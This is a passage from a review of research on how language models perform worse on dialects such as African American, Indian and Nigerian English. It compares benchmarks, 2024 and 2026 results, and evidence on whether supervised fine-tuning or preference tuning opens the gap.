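A second way is to pay speakers to rewrite the questions. For ReDial, Lin, Mao and colleagues took 1,216 questions from seven existing benchmarks: HumanEval and MBPP (short Python programs), GSM8K and SVAMP (school mathematics), LogicBench and Folio (logical deduction), and AsyncHow (planning, where the model works out the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps). Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote the questions, and those who rewrote the programming questions had a background in computer science. One speaker rewrote each question and another checked that it sounded natural. People who don't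 speak AAE then checked that the rewrites kept the essential information. GPT-4o looked for remaining errors, and a person reviewed every question it flagged.

The speakers changed much more than grammar. In the AAE version, a question about how much money John is missing became "How much money John be missin' if he got $50". An instruction to encode the answer in a pair of tags became one to "wrap it up" inside them, a change that no set of grammar rules would produce. This makes the comparison less controlled, because a rewritten question may differ from the original in grammar, vocabulary, formality and length all at once. The speakers were also a narrow group. Eleven of the 13 gave personal details, and all eleven were between 23 and 35 and had a degree.

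The third way is to collect English that people produced without a standard text in front of them. *MD3* (2023) contains 20 hours of recorded conversation from India, Nigeria and the United States. The speakers played two games. In one, a player describes a picture so that a partner can pick it out from twelve similar ones. The other is the word game whose transcripts Ryan and colleagues used. The dialect is natural because nobody told the speakers which words or grammar to use. However, the scores are hard to compare between countries because the conversations differ.

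M-MD3 restores some of the control. Tran and colleagues describe it as a test that combines natural American and Indian dialogues with altered copies, some moved towards a dialect and others towards the standard. Models did consistently worse on Indian English, whether they had to produce the secret word or choose it from a list.

BESSTIE tests whether models recognise sentiment and sarcasm in British, Indian and Australian English. It has no matched pairs either, so a low score on Indian sarcasm could mean that the model misread the English or that the sarcasm was subtler. Location is also an imperfect guide to dialect. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), which describes a similar test of online reviews, acknowledges that not everyone who posts a review in Australia uses Australian English.

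| Test | Where the dialect text comes from | Varieties | Nigerian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALUE | Rules | AAE | None |
| Multi-VALUE | Rules | About 50, including AAE, Indian and Singapore English | Rule-made only |
| ReDial | Rewriting by speakers | AAE | None |
| MD3 | Recorded games | American, Indian, Nigerian | Natural, but without matched standard versions |
| M-MD3 | Recorded games and altered copies | American, Indian | None |
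| BESSTIE | Natural text | British, Indian, Australian | None |

None of these tests contains questions that Nigerian speakers rewrote from standard English, so they can't measure for Nigerian English what ReDial measures for AAE.

*EnDive* (2025) is one of two broader collections that don't fit neatly into the table. It covers five varieties and, by Tran and colleagues' count, 12 datasets, and it too finds consistent drops. EnDive gave GPT-4o three example translations for each variety and asked it to rewrite standard questions in the same way. This produces more fluent text than rules do, but a model that handles a dialect badly may also write it badly, a concern Lin and colleagues raise about all tests of this kind. EnDive also leaves out translations nearly identical to the original, which makes the test more sensitive but probably overstates the gap for people whose writing is close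 to the standard.

DialectBench is the broadest of all, with 281 varieties from 40 groups of languages and dialects, but that breadth is less useful for English. Its dialect-identification task sorts English into British, American and generic, with no label for Indian or Australian English, as Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) note in *DiaLLM*, which used the task.

### ReDial's results from 2024

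Lin and colleagues tested 13 models between September and December 2024. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are best treated as historical. The tested models' average pass rate was 0.597 on questions in standard English and 0.529 on questions in AAE, a gap of 6.8 percentage points. The gap was nine points on planning, about seven on programming, and about six each on mathematics and logic.

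GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 11.6 points, which fell to 4.3 when the researchers prompted it to think step by step. The gap for o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, was only 2.6. But seven of the 12 models that Lin and colleagues tested both ways had a wider gap with step-by-step prompting than without it. GPT-4's gap, for example, grew from 6.7 points to 11.5.

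Most of GPT-4o's 11.6-point gap came from the planning task. On its 240 questions, the model scored 78.3% in SAE and 31.2% in AAE, which accounts for 9.3 points of the overall gap. When told to think step by step, it scored 76.2% in SAE and 66.2% in AAE. One plausible explanation is that GPT-4o tended to work through the SAE questions without being told to, but answered many of the AAE ones straight away. If so, much of the gap on this task came from answering too hastily rather than from failing to understand AAE, though an AAE speaker would have received the wrong answer either way.

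Formatting instructions also caused trouble. The programming questions tell the model to give its function a fixed name, and GPT-4o sometimes took the AAE wording for a general remark. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, however, did better in AAE, solving 92.0% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 68.0% of the same problems in SAE. Since it could solve 92.0% of them in AAE, something other than their mathematical difficulty must have lowered its SAE score. With step-by-step prompting, it scored 86.7% in SAE and 92.7% in AAE.

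### Newer models on the same questions

In 2026, Yang rebuilt the benchmark by removing duplicates, repairing corrupted questions, converting the whole set to multiple choice and making the planning task harder by requiring answers in seconds. The revised version has 1,200 questions, about 300 for each type of task. Yang tested eight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-5.5 families, each both with step-by-step prompting and with an instruction not to reason. AAE scores were lower in all 16 comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.7 points.

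| Model | Tested | Prompt | SAE | AAE | Gap | Extra errors on AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 2024 | Plain | 59.7 | 52.9 | 6.8 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Plain | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 | 24% |
| o1 | 2024 | Plain | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2024 | Step by step | 75.9 | 71.1 | 4.9 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2026 | Step by step | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 17% |
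| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | No reasoning | 63.3 | 59.6 | 3.7 | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Step by step | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 35% |
| Qwen 3 (larger model) | 2026 | Step by step | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 57% |

The last column shows how many more questions the model got wrong in AAE than in SAE, as a percentage of its SAE errors. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by a tenth of a point from the difference between the scores shown.

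Model size and general ability didn't predict the gap well. With step-by-step prompting, Qwen 3 8B had the smallest gap, at 1.5 points. The larger Qwen model had a gap of 4.4 points, even though its SAE score was the highest of all the models.

A drop of around three points also appears in Vietnamese. For their own benchmark, Tran and colleagues had speakers rewrite 400 standard Vietnamese questions in six regional dialects. Ten models scored 2.8 points lower on average on the rewritten questions, but the losses varied greatly by region. Scores fell by 6.2 points on one central dialect and did not fall on the northern one, on which the written standard is largely based.

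### Email assistants and rule-made dialect

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, tested whether an email assistant performs worse when a user words the same request differently. Their models were the most recent in these studies, and the main one was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They used three sets of tasks: 400 questions about the contents of a mailbox (EnronQA), 50 conversations in which the assistant must call the right software tools (ToolTalk), and 90 office tasks such as sending or deleting messages (WorkBench). They used the Multi-VALUE program to turn the requests into Indian, Singapore, Nigerian and Black South African English. The study did not include AAE.

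The table gives the change in GPT-5.6 Terra's score in points. An asterisk marks a change significant at the 5% level, without correction for multiple comparisons.

| Version of the request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (score) | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
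| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Casual wording | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Formal wording | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Indirect wording | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |

The losses on EnronQA are consistent but small. A loss of 2.7 points is about 11 questions out of 400. The assistant could fail a question by not finding the right email, or by finding it and answering badly. Averaged over the four varieties, accuracy fell by 3.0 points, but the share of questions for which the assistant found the right email fell by only 0.9 points, so most of the loss came from bad answers after it had found the email. The ToolTalk losses are larger but less certain, since 14.7 points is only about seven conversations out of 50.

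Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, on the first two sets of tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored best on the original wording but had significant losses in six of the eight dialect comparisons, compared with four for GPT-5.4 Mini and none for Kimi K2.6. The difference may be partly statistical, since losses are easier to detect in a model that makes few random errors.

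These figures come from what Chen and colleagues call a deliberate worst case, with the program set to maximum feature density so that it applied every documented feature it could. They also took less care over how natural the dialect text was than over the other rewordings. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the casual, formal and indirect requests by hand, but they included no dialect requests, and an automatic check for whether a text reads like something a person would type didn't cover them either. The study shows that the assistants are sensitive to these grammatical features, but it doesn't measure how much help a typical Nigerian or Indian user loses.

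The rows for wording show that formal phrasing hurt performance on ToolTalk about as much as Indian English did, and indirect phrasing hurt it more. The dialect losses still matter, because an office worker can learn to be more direct with an assistant more easily than they can change the grammar they have used all their life. But a researcher who finds a drop on dialect text needs to check whether the rewriting also made the request less direct.

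### Does rule-made dialect give the same answer as speakers' own?

Lin and colleagues checked this by applying the rules to ReDial's standard questions at several densities and testing five models on the results. Scores generally fell further as the density rose. But even at full density, the rule-made text lowered scores much less than the text speakers had written. The exception was Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, which lost more on the rule-made version.

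Earlier evidence seems to point the other way. *Multi-VALUE* reports that scores on rule-made text predict scores on human translations. In VALUE, RoBERTa scored 94.6% on standard movie-review sentences, 92.4% on the rule-made AAE version and 92.0% on a "gold" set that AAE speakers approved. The two kinds of AAE therefore looked almost equally hard for the model.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. When Ziems and colleagues built the gold sets, speakers could accept the program's sentence or write their own, and they accepted it about 70% of the time. Most of the gold text is therefore rule-made, so similar scores are to be expected. GLUE also leaves little room for idiom because it consists mostly of single sentences and sentence pairs, whereas a ReDial question usually runs to several sentences and includes instructions that speakers rewrite in a conversational tone.

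If idiom and tone cause much of the drop in scores, they should help predict which questions GPT-4o fails. Lin and colleagues looked for the vocabulary items that best distinguish the AAE questions from the standard ones, and the apostrophe, *up*, *in*, *gon* and *gotta* ranked highest. GPT-4o's score tended to drop more on questions that contained more of these items, with a correlation of 0.32 in magnitude. For a list of 12 textbook AAE words, it was 0.26. Both correlations are weak, and they are close enough that the missing idioms can explain only part of the difference.

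Another possibility is that models are reacting to the casual tone of the AAE questions and would do as badly on casual standard English. Lin and colleagues didn't test casual standard English, so ReDial alone can't rule this out. The email study is some evidence against it, since casual wording had no significant effect on any of the three sets of tasks. But a language model wrote those casual requests, and they were about email, not mathematics or logic.

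Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Researchers measure unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each next piece of text is as hard as choosing among ten equally likely options. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, average perplexity was 9.4 on ReDial's standard questions and 17.5 on the AAE ones. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard questions until their perplexity was higher than that of the AAE questions. Both larger models in this experiment still did better on the misspelled questions than on the AAE ones.

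Yang found something similar with nine smaller open models, which lost 3.09 points on average when questions were in AAE but only 0.04 to 1.23 points when the standard questions contained typing noise or had gone through machine translation. One kind of noise, dropping 15% of the characters, raised perplexity more than AAE did. The comparison is limited because random typos can fall anywhere in a question, while speakers rewrote the instructions and conditions that a model needs to follow. It is also odd that small models lost so little from translation, since the languages included Khmer and Yoruba. Perhaps the models got many of these questions wrong, or guessed, in every version.

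Rule-made text can make the gap look too small because it leaves out idiom, or too large because it packs in more dialect features than people normally use. It is most useful for finding which features cause errors. Text written by speakers is better evidence of the gap's size, although ReDial's writers were also trying to write in AAE, and someone typing a quick question to a chatbot may use fewer AAE features.

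### Are models improving, or are the tests nearly solved?

With step-by-step prompting, the average gap fell from about 7.0 points across 12 models in 2024 to about 3.5 across eight in 2026. The revision of the test probably explains little of this drop, since Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a gap of 4.9 points on the old version and 4.4 on the new one. This comparison relies on only one model, but it suggests that newer models lose fewer points on AAE.

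A smaller gap in points could simply mean that there are fewer errors left to make. GPT-5.5 scored above 93% on three of the four standard tasks when it reasoned step by step, so these tasks are nearly solved. Mathematics shows the effect most clearly. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 76.3% in SAE and 69.3% in AAE, a gap of seven points. With reasoning, it scored 94.0% and 92.0%, a gap of two. Reasoning removed most of the errors in both dialects, but GPT-5.5 still made about 30% more errors in AAE, as it had without reasoning. The two-point gap is a difference of only six questions, but GPT-5.5 Mini shows the same pattern. With reasoning, its gap fell from 10.0 points to 2.7, while its extra errors in AAE went from 28% to 37%.

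The results on the logic questions suggest that the gap will not close completely soon. With step-by-step prompting, even GPT-5.5 scored only 80.4% on them in SAE and 76.8% in AAE. AAE users of the newest models tested get many more correct answers than they did in 2024 and lose fewer points relative to SAE users, but there is no sign that their share of the remaining errors is shrinking.

Flawed questions also matter more when scores are high. GPT-5.5's gap of 3.1 points amounts to about 37 questions. If rewriting accidentally changed the correct answer to 2% of the AAE questions, those 24 questions could explain up to two-thirds of the gap. Lin and colleagues give an example of an AAE question that confused GPT-4o. As they quote it, the question says that a man sold four fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and then that he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie" on Sunday. The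 most natural reading of the second statement contradicts the first, so the rewriting may be at fault. In the Vietnamese benchmark, two reviewers checked every rewritten question and judged that 6.5% had lost some of their meaning.

A more convincing test for current models would use harder questions and have several AAE speakers independently solve each rewritten question to confirm that it still has the same answer. It would also include a casual version in standard English, so that researchers could separate the effects of dialect and tone.

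### A gap in a finished model

Nearly all these scores come from models that had already been post-trained, so they don't show whether alignment created the gap, narrowed it or left it unchanged. Lin and colleagues note that the GPT models still have a gap after general fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but these models differ in size, data, design and training method. Yang trained no models and says the experiments therefore can't identify at what point the disparities arise.

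Dialect gaps also appear in models that have had no alignment. RoBERTa had no preference tuning or assistant training, and it still lost about two points on AAE movie reviews. Painter and colleagues tested the base model Llama-3.1-8B before doing any training of their own, and it averaged 52.9 on GLUE and 43.2 on VALUE. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because GLUE includes a task that VALUE leaves out, but a difference of nearly ten points without preference tuning suggests that alignment doesn't cause the whole gap.

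## Which stage of training opens the gap?

In the main study that tests models before and after each stage of post-training, most of the gap between American and other Englishes appears during SFT, and preference tuning adds little. It is less clear that SFT causes the gap, because the base models in that study could barely do the task, so a gap could hardly have appeared in their results. Other evidence suggests that base models already handle some dialects worse than SAE.

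### Four chat models, stage by stage

In their word-game experiment, Ryan and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, all with about seven billion parameters. They downloaded versions that developers had released while building four chat models from 2023, and did no training themselves.

| Chat model | Base model | Main SFT data | Preference method | Who judged the answers |
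|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | Unpublished | RLHF | People |
| Tülu 2 DPO | Llama 2 | A mixture that includes ShareGPT | DPO | GPT-4 |
| Zephyr | Mistral | UltraChat | DPO | GPT-4 |
| Starling | Mistral | A mixture that includes ShareGPT | Reinforcement learning | GPT-4 |

Each model received a short description of the game and a transcript, and had to name the secret word within ten tokens (chunks of text, often a whole word or part of one). An answer that contained a forbidden word counted as wrong. Ryan and colleagues left out games in which the human players had failed.

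Before tuning, Llama 2 solved about 5% of the games and Mistral about 8%, whichever country the players came from. The table shows how many points each group gained from two different ways of applying SFT to Mistral. OpenChat 3.5 is the SFT model that Starling was built on.

| SFT model | American | Nigerian | Indian | Growth in American–Nigerian gap | Growth in American–Indian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
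| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 | 8.4 | 16.0 |

Across all the models, the gap between varieties was about 1 point before tuning and as much as 17.1 points after it. In the Mistral models, every group gained a great deal, but some gained more than others. Of the two SFT models, OpenChat would serve Indian speakers better, since it solves roughly 28% of the Indian games compared with 23% for the other, even though it leaves Indian speakers further behind American ones.

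The order of the groups is the same in both rows despite different SFT data. This is some reassurance, but the rows share a base model and a set of games, so they are not independent evidence. The order differs for Yi-6B-Chat, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI and outside the two main families. It went through SFT without preference tuning and gained 7.41 points on Indian games, 3.98 on American and 2.39 on Nigerian. These gains are small enough that their order could partly be due to chance, but they count against any claim that SFT always favours American English.

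Another Chinese model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, at first seemed to get worse with tuning because it had learned to explain its guesses and used up its ten tokens before reaching the secret word. When Ryan and colleagues allowed 100 tokens and used the model's own chat format, it scored higher than the base model and did best on American games.

### What preference tuning added

The preference stage changed the scores much less. When Zephyr's developers applied DPO to the Mistral SFT model, the only significant change was a gain on American games. Scores did not change significantly for any dialect between OpenChat and Starling, though the largest fall was on Nigerian games. Ryan and colleagues take these results as a sign that preference tuning also widens the gap.

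The evidence for that is weak. A significant gain for one group and a nonsignificant gain for another don't show that the two gains differ. For example, a gain of 4 points with a margin of error of 3 is significant and a gain of 3 points with a margin of 4 is not, yet the gains are only a point apart. American gains are also easier to detect because the dataset has 1,629 American games, against 1,103 Indian and 957 Nigerian, across the word and picture games. A proper test would put a margin of error on the change in the gap.

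The experiment can separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning only in the three models that learned from GPT-4's preferences. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, was tuned on human preferences, but Meta never released the version between SFT and RLHF. Preference tuning had little effect on the gap in the first three models, but the experiment can't show whether tuning on human preferences would have a larger effect.

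### Did SFT create the gap or reveal it?

A model near the floor of a test can't show much of a gap, so SFT may have revealed a difference that the base model already had. A little arithmetic shows how hard it is to rule this out. Suppose that a base model plays the game properly in only a share $a$ of cases, and that when it does, it finds the word with probability $u_g$ for speakers from group $g$. Its score is then

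$$S_g = a\,u_g$$

and the gap between two groups is $a$ times the difference in $u_g$. If SFT only teaches the model to play, it raises $a$ and leaves every $u_g$ alone, so the ratio between the groups' scores stays the same.

After SFT, OpenChat solved roughly 44% of American games and 28% of Indian ones, a ratio of 0.64. The base model solved about 8% of American games, so at the same ratio it would have solved about 5% of Indian ones, a gap of about 3 points. The measured gap was closer to 1 point, but with 500 games per country, the margin of error on a gap between scores this low is about 3 points either way. A model that understood Indian players much less well from the start could easily have produced the base scores that Ryan and colleagues found.

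The base model might score high enough on the word game to reveal a gap if it were shown a few finished games or asked to pick the word from a list. The original prompt contained no solved example, although the same researchers included one when they tested question answering in nine languages. One could also measure how much probability the model gives to the secret word instead of asking it to guess. If the American advantage appeared in any of these tests before SFT, SFT would not be its source.

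### Were the Indian games simply harder?

The games themselves could also explain the result. A difference in difficulty usually cancels out when the gap is compared before and after training, because the model plays the same games both times. It doesn't cancel out here because the base model fails nearly every game, so harder hints barely lower its score until it has learned to play. In principle, harder Indian hints could account for all of the measured growth in the gap.

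The games come from *MD3*, a dataset that used one pool of secret words in all three countries. *MD3* acknowledges that some words were clearly harder for players outside the United States, and that the list probably still favours Western people and things. Players skipped 23.7% of the words in Nigeria, 12.9% in India and 12.0% in the United States.

These skip rates don't fit the models' results well. The Mistral models did worst on the Indian games, where players skipped hardly more words than Americans did. If unfamiliar words were the main problem, the Nigerian games should have been the hardest. Skipping may have made the Nigerian set easier, though, by removing the words that gave players the most trouble.

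Players also hinted in different ways. One American described Steve Jobs as a boss on the level of Bill Gates whose company's logo is a bitten fruit, so a model needs to know about Apple. A Nigerian pair reached "science fiction" in steps. The guesser listed the three classes in a senior secondary school, and the other player picked the middle one, science. The guesser then supplied "fiction" as the name for a film that isn't real, and the other player asked for the two words to be joined. Both words are in the transcript, so a model mostly needs to follow the conversation. Neither game is obviously harder, but they test different skills, and grammar is a small part of the difference.

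The samples are also narrow. All 27 Indian speakers were recruited in Hyderabad as native speakers of Telugu, and the 39 Nigerians were recruited as native speakers of Yoruba. The 38 Americans came from the western states and included some speakers of AAE, so the "American" score does not measure SAE alone. Each person played many games, so a few players with an unusual style could shift a country's result, and a margin of error that treats every game as independent is probably too small. Transcription seems a lesser worry, since in nearly every case someone from the speakers' own country transcribed the speech and a second person checked it. However, the American recordings had less background noise.

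One way to separate language from content is to edit the transcripts. Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2025), in *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, did this for M-MD3, which includes a copy of the Indian games with the dialect features removed. If a model does better on that copy than on the original, the dialect features lowered its score, and any remaining gap with the American games must come mostly from hints, topics and habits of play. They found a consistent gap in favour of American English, but smaller models performed more evenly across dialects after fine-tuning, so further training on a task can narrow a gap as well as widen it.

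In later work on the same data, *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter*, Srirag and colleagues, including *MD3*'s first author, acknowledge the limits of the match by calling paired conversations "pseudo-parallel". Transcripts that Indian speakers rewrote from American ones, or the reverse, would better support a claim about dialect.

### Signs of a difference before tuning

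If SFT reveals a difference that already existed, there should be traces of it in base models. Yang looked for them in several places, starting with the tokens. A tokeniser splits text into tokens before a model processes it, and tends to keep common words whole, so "building" may be a single token while "buildin'" becomes three. Across seven tokenisers, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's, AAE tweets took an average of about seven more tokens per hundred words than the same tweets rewritten in SAE.

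That is a real cost for anyone who pays by the token, but it explains little about the word game. Yang found that rule-made Indian English took *fewer* tokens than SAE, and Indian speakers are the group that gained least in the experiment by Ryan and colleagues. (Transcribed speech may behave differently from rule-made text.)

Yang also tested whether word splitting causes the accuracy gap. Nine tuned models answered ReDial questions twice, once with their normal tokens and once with every word broken into single characters, which removed SAE's advantage of having its words kept whole. The gap between SAE and AAE widened in five models and narrowed in four, about what chance would produce, so the way a tokeniser splits a question at inference doesn't seem to be the main problem. The test can't rule out an effect from training, because the models had learned from normally split text throughout,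 and any habits they formed then would persist when the input changed.

The most direct evidence about base models is prediction loss, the quantity that training on text reduces. For a text $x$ made of $|x|$ tokens, it is

$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. Yang computed the loss on both versions of 1,200 ReDial questions for nine base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. It was higher on AAE in all nine, by 0.47 to 0.66 and by 0.56 on average. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Since $e^{0.56} \approx 1.75$, SAE tokens were on average about 1.75 times as probable to the models as AAE tokens.

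Post-training can't have caused the higher loss on AAE, because these models hadn't been post-trained. But higher loss doesn't necessarily mean worse understanding. A model that understood AAE perfectly should still give it a lower probability if AAE is rare in writing. Typing errors also raise the loss, yet they reduced the accuracy of Yang's models far less than AAE did. The loss gap shows that AAE is less familiar to base models, but not how many more questions they would get wrong in AAE.

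### What the gradients can and can't show

Yang's most striking claim concerns how models learn. During training, a model's parameters shift a little after each batch of text, in the direction that most reduces the loss. That direction is given by the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter:

$$g(x;\theta) = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(x;\theta)$$

Two texts that would teach a model similar things should have gradients that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Each gradient has billions of numbers, too many to store for every question, so Yang compressed each one to 8,192 numbers in a way that roughly preserves the similarities.

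Yang found that the gradients for the SAE and AAE versions of a question were less similar (0.35 on average) than even those for unrelated SAE questions (0.57). Yang concludes that it is harder for models to learn from the same content in a dialect than from unrelated content in standard English.

A simpler explanation is that the supposedly unrelated questions are fairly similar. Yang deliberately made the benchmark they come from uniform, with multiple-choice answers throughout. Every SAE planning question labels its steps in the same way and includes the same sentence about ordering constraints. The loss is averaged over all tokens, including these repeated ones, so two SAE questions about different plans will have partly the same gradient. The speakers who wrote the AAE versions were free to reword the repeated lines.

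Yang's controls support this reading. When 5% of the characters in an SAE question were replaced at random, its similarity to the original was 0.50, also below the 0.57 for unrelated questions. Switching between capital and small letters throughout a question, which leaves every word in place, lowered the similarity to 0.29, less than for AAE. Few people would say that a question in odd capitals has less in common with the original than a different question does. The measure seems to depend heavily on the surface form of a text, and 0.57 is a high baseline because the SAE questions are so similar in form.

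The step from "different" to "harder to learn from" also needs more support. A gradient that points in another direction means that a model would learn something different from the text, which might be easy or hard to learn. Gradient similarity averaged 0.348 for questions that a model got right in both versions and 0.354 for the rest. Yang reasonably reads this as proof that difficult questions aren't behind the result, but it also means that low similarity is almost no help in predicting which AAE questions a model will fail.

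The test would be more informative if it also compared unrelated AAE questions with each other, and SAE questions with SAE text in a completely different format. If unrelated AAE questions also scored about 0.57, the measure would mainly reflect style.

A more modest reading of the gradients bears on SFT. If text in SAE and text in AAE push a model's parameters in different directions, then what the model learns from SFT examples in SAE may carry over only partly to questions in AAE. Dialect speakers would then gain less, without anyone intending it. Nobody has shown that this happens, and Yang trained no models, but one could test it by fine-tuning a base model on SAE examples alone and tracking its scores in both SAE and AAE.

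### A staged comparison in which the gap narrowed

Painter and colleagues did train models. They first trained three models further on predicting text (continued pretraining), using about 20 million tokens of speech and writing in 18 varieties of English. They then applied SFT on ordinary answers in standard English, followed by one of three preference methods (DPO, GRPO or GSPO). GRPO and GSPO are forms of reinforcement learning that sample several answers to a prompt and reward the better ones.

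Models from every training stage were tested on GLUE, which is in Standard American English (SAE), and on VALUE, a version of GLUE converted by rules into African American English (AAE). The difference between the average scores on the two benchmarks gives a rough measure of the dialect gap at each stage.

| Model | Measure | Start | Continued pretraining | SFT | DPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
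| Llama-3.1-8B | GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| | VALUE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 43.7 | 42.8 |
| | Gap | 9.7 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| | VALUE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 66.0 |
| | Gap | 12.3 | 8.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 |
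| | VALUE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 45.5 | 43.4 |
| | Gap | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 7.7 |

In all three models, SFT raised the AAE score more than the SAE score, the opposite of what happened in the word game. The base model Llama-3.1-8B also had a wider gap than any of its later versions, so on this evidence SFT doesn't open the gap.

The exact sizes of these differences are unreliable. GLUE includes a task that VALUE leaves out, and Qwen's negative gap more likely reflects that mismatch than a greater ability in AAE. Continued pretraining had also just lowered nearly all of these scores, so some of the gain from SFT was recovery. Classifying sentences in rule-generated AAE is also a different task from following two Indian players in a guessing game.

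Gemma's gap narrowed during SFT, but its performance still got worse for AAE speakers. Its SAE score fell by 12.0 points and its AAE score by 9.1. Llama's SAE score fell by 3.6 points, while its AAE score rose by 0.6.

The preference methods then changed every GLUE and VALUE average by less than two points, which fits the small effects in Zephyr and Starling. Some scores on other tests changed more. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama fell from 45.6 to 30.7 with GRPO, while Qwen rose from 53.7 to 74.2 with DPO. Gemma's score for distinguishing British, American and generic English fell from 26.4 to 13.7 with DPO.

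However, this tuning rewarded dialect directly. Painter and colleagues made the DPO pairs by using rules to convert each preferred answer into Australian, Indian or Northern British English, with the original standard version as the rejected answer. Dialect features carried 80% of the weight in the reward for GRPO and GSPO. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding dialect in a model's answers changes how the model writes but does little for its scores on dialect input. It didn't test what happens when judges reward whatever they like, as in most preference tuning.

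### Is American training data the reason?

One explanation for an American advantage is that developers tune their models on mostly American text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, checked this with 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as *color* and *colour* or *elevator* and *lift*. They counted both forms in six collections of pretraining text and 21 public datasets for post-training. American forms were more common in all 27, and made up 76% of the nearly 29 million matches in the post-training data.

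The audit covers versions of at least nine datasets used to train the models Ryan and colleagues tested. The percentages below are averages over the word pairs, so a few very common words can't dominate them.

| Dataset | Where the developers used it | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | SFT for Zephyr | 90.3% | 75.7% |
| ShareGPT | SFT for Tülu 2 and OpenChat | 91.4% | 79.7% |
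| OpenAssistant | SFT for Tülu 2 and OpenChat | 92.6% | 76.9% |
| OpenOrca | SFT for Tülu 2 and OpenChat | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| FLAN | SFT for Tülu 2 | 76.2% | 69.9% |
| LIMA | SFT for Tülu 2 | 89.1% | 74.6% |
| WizardLM Evol-Instruct | SFT for Tülu 2 | 95.2% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning for Tülu 2 and Zephyr | 90.5% | 77.8% |
| Nectar | Preference tuning for Starling | 93.2% | 79.4% |
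| Six pretraining collections | Not specific to these models | 72.9% to 86.8% | 61.4% to 75.0% |

Seven of the nine datasets use more American spelling than any of the pretraining collections, while FLAN and OpenOrca fall within the pretraining range. This mostly fits the idea that post-training tilts a model further towards American English than web text already had. But the preference data is about as American as most of the SFT data, and preference tuning barely changed the gap. The American share alone therefore can't explain why the gap appeared during SFT instead. How much new behaviour a model learns at each stage may matter more, since these models first learned to do the task during SFT.

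British spelling is also a weak proxy for Indian and Nigerian English. Schools and courts in both countries have traditionally followed British conventions, yet the two groups gained different amounts. A dataset could contain many uses of *colour* and *lorry* but no sentences like "I am having a doubt". Testing the explanation properly would require counting Indian and Nigerian features in the same data, which is harder because there is no ready list of one-to-one pairs.

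Nayeem and Rafiei also ran their own before-and-after comparison. They put each pair of spellings into the same short sentence, such as "The word is colour", and measured how much higher the loss was for the British version. To keep the comparison fair, they used only pairs whose sentences had the same number of tokens.

| Model family | Extra loss on British spelling, base model | After post-training |
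|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.303 | 0.420 |

The extra loss was already present in the base models and grew with post-training in all five families. Nayeem and Rafiei note that this doesn't isolate a cause. The tuned models may have become more American, or tuning may have made them more confident in general. A model that gives even more probability to its most likely words and even less to the others will have larger differences in loss everywhere, including between *color* and *colour*, without any new preference for American spelling. Comparing pairs that have nothing to do with region, such as a common word and a rarer synonym, would help distinguish the two explanations.

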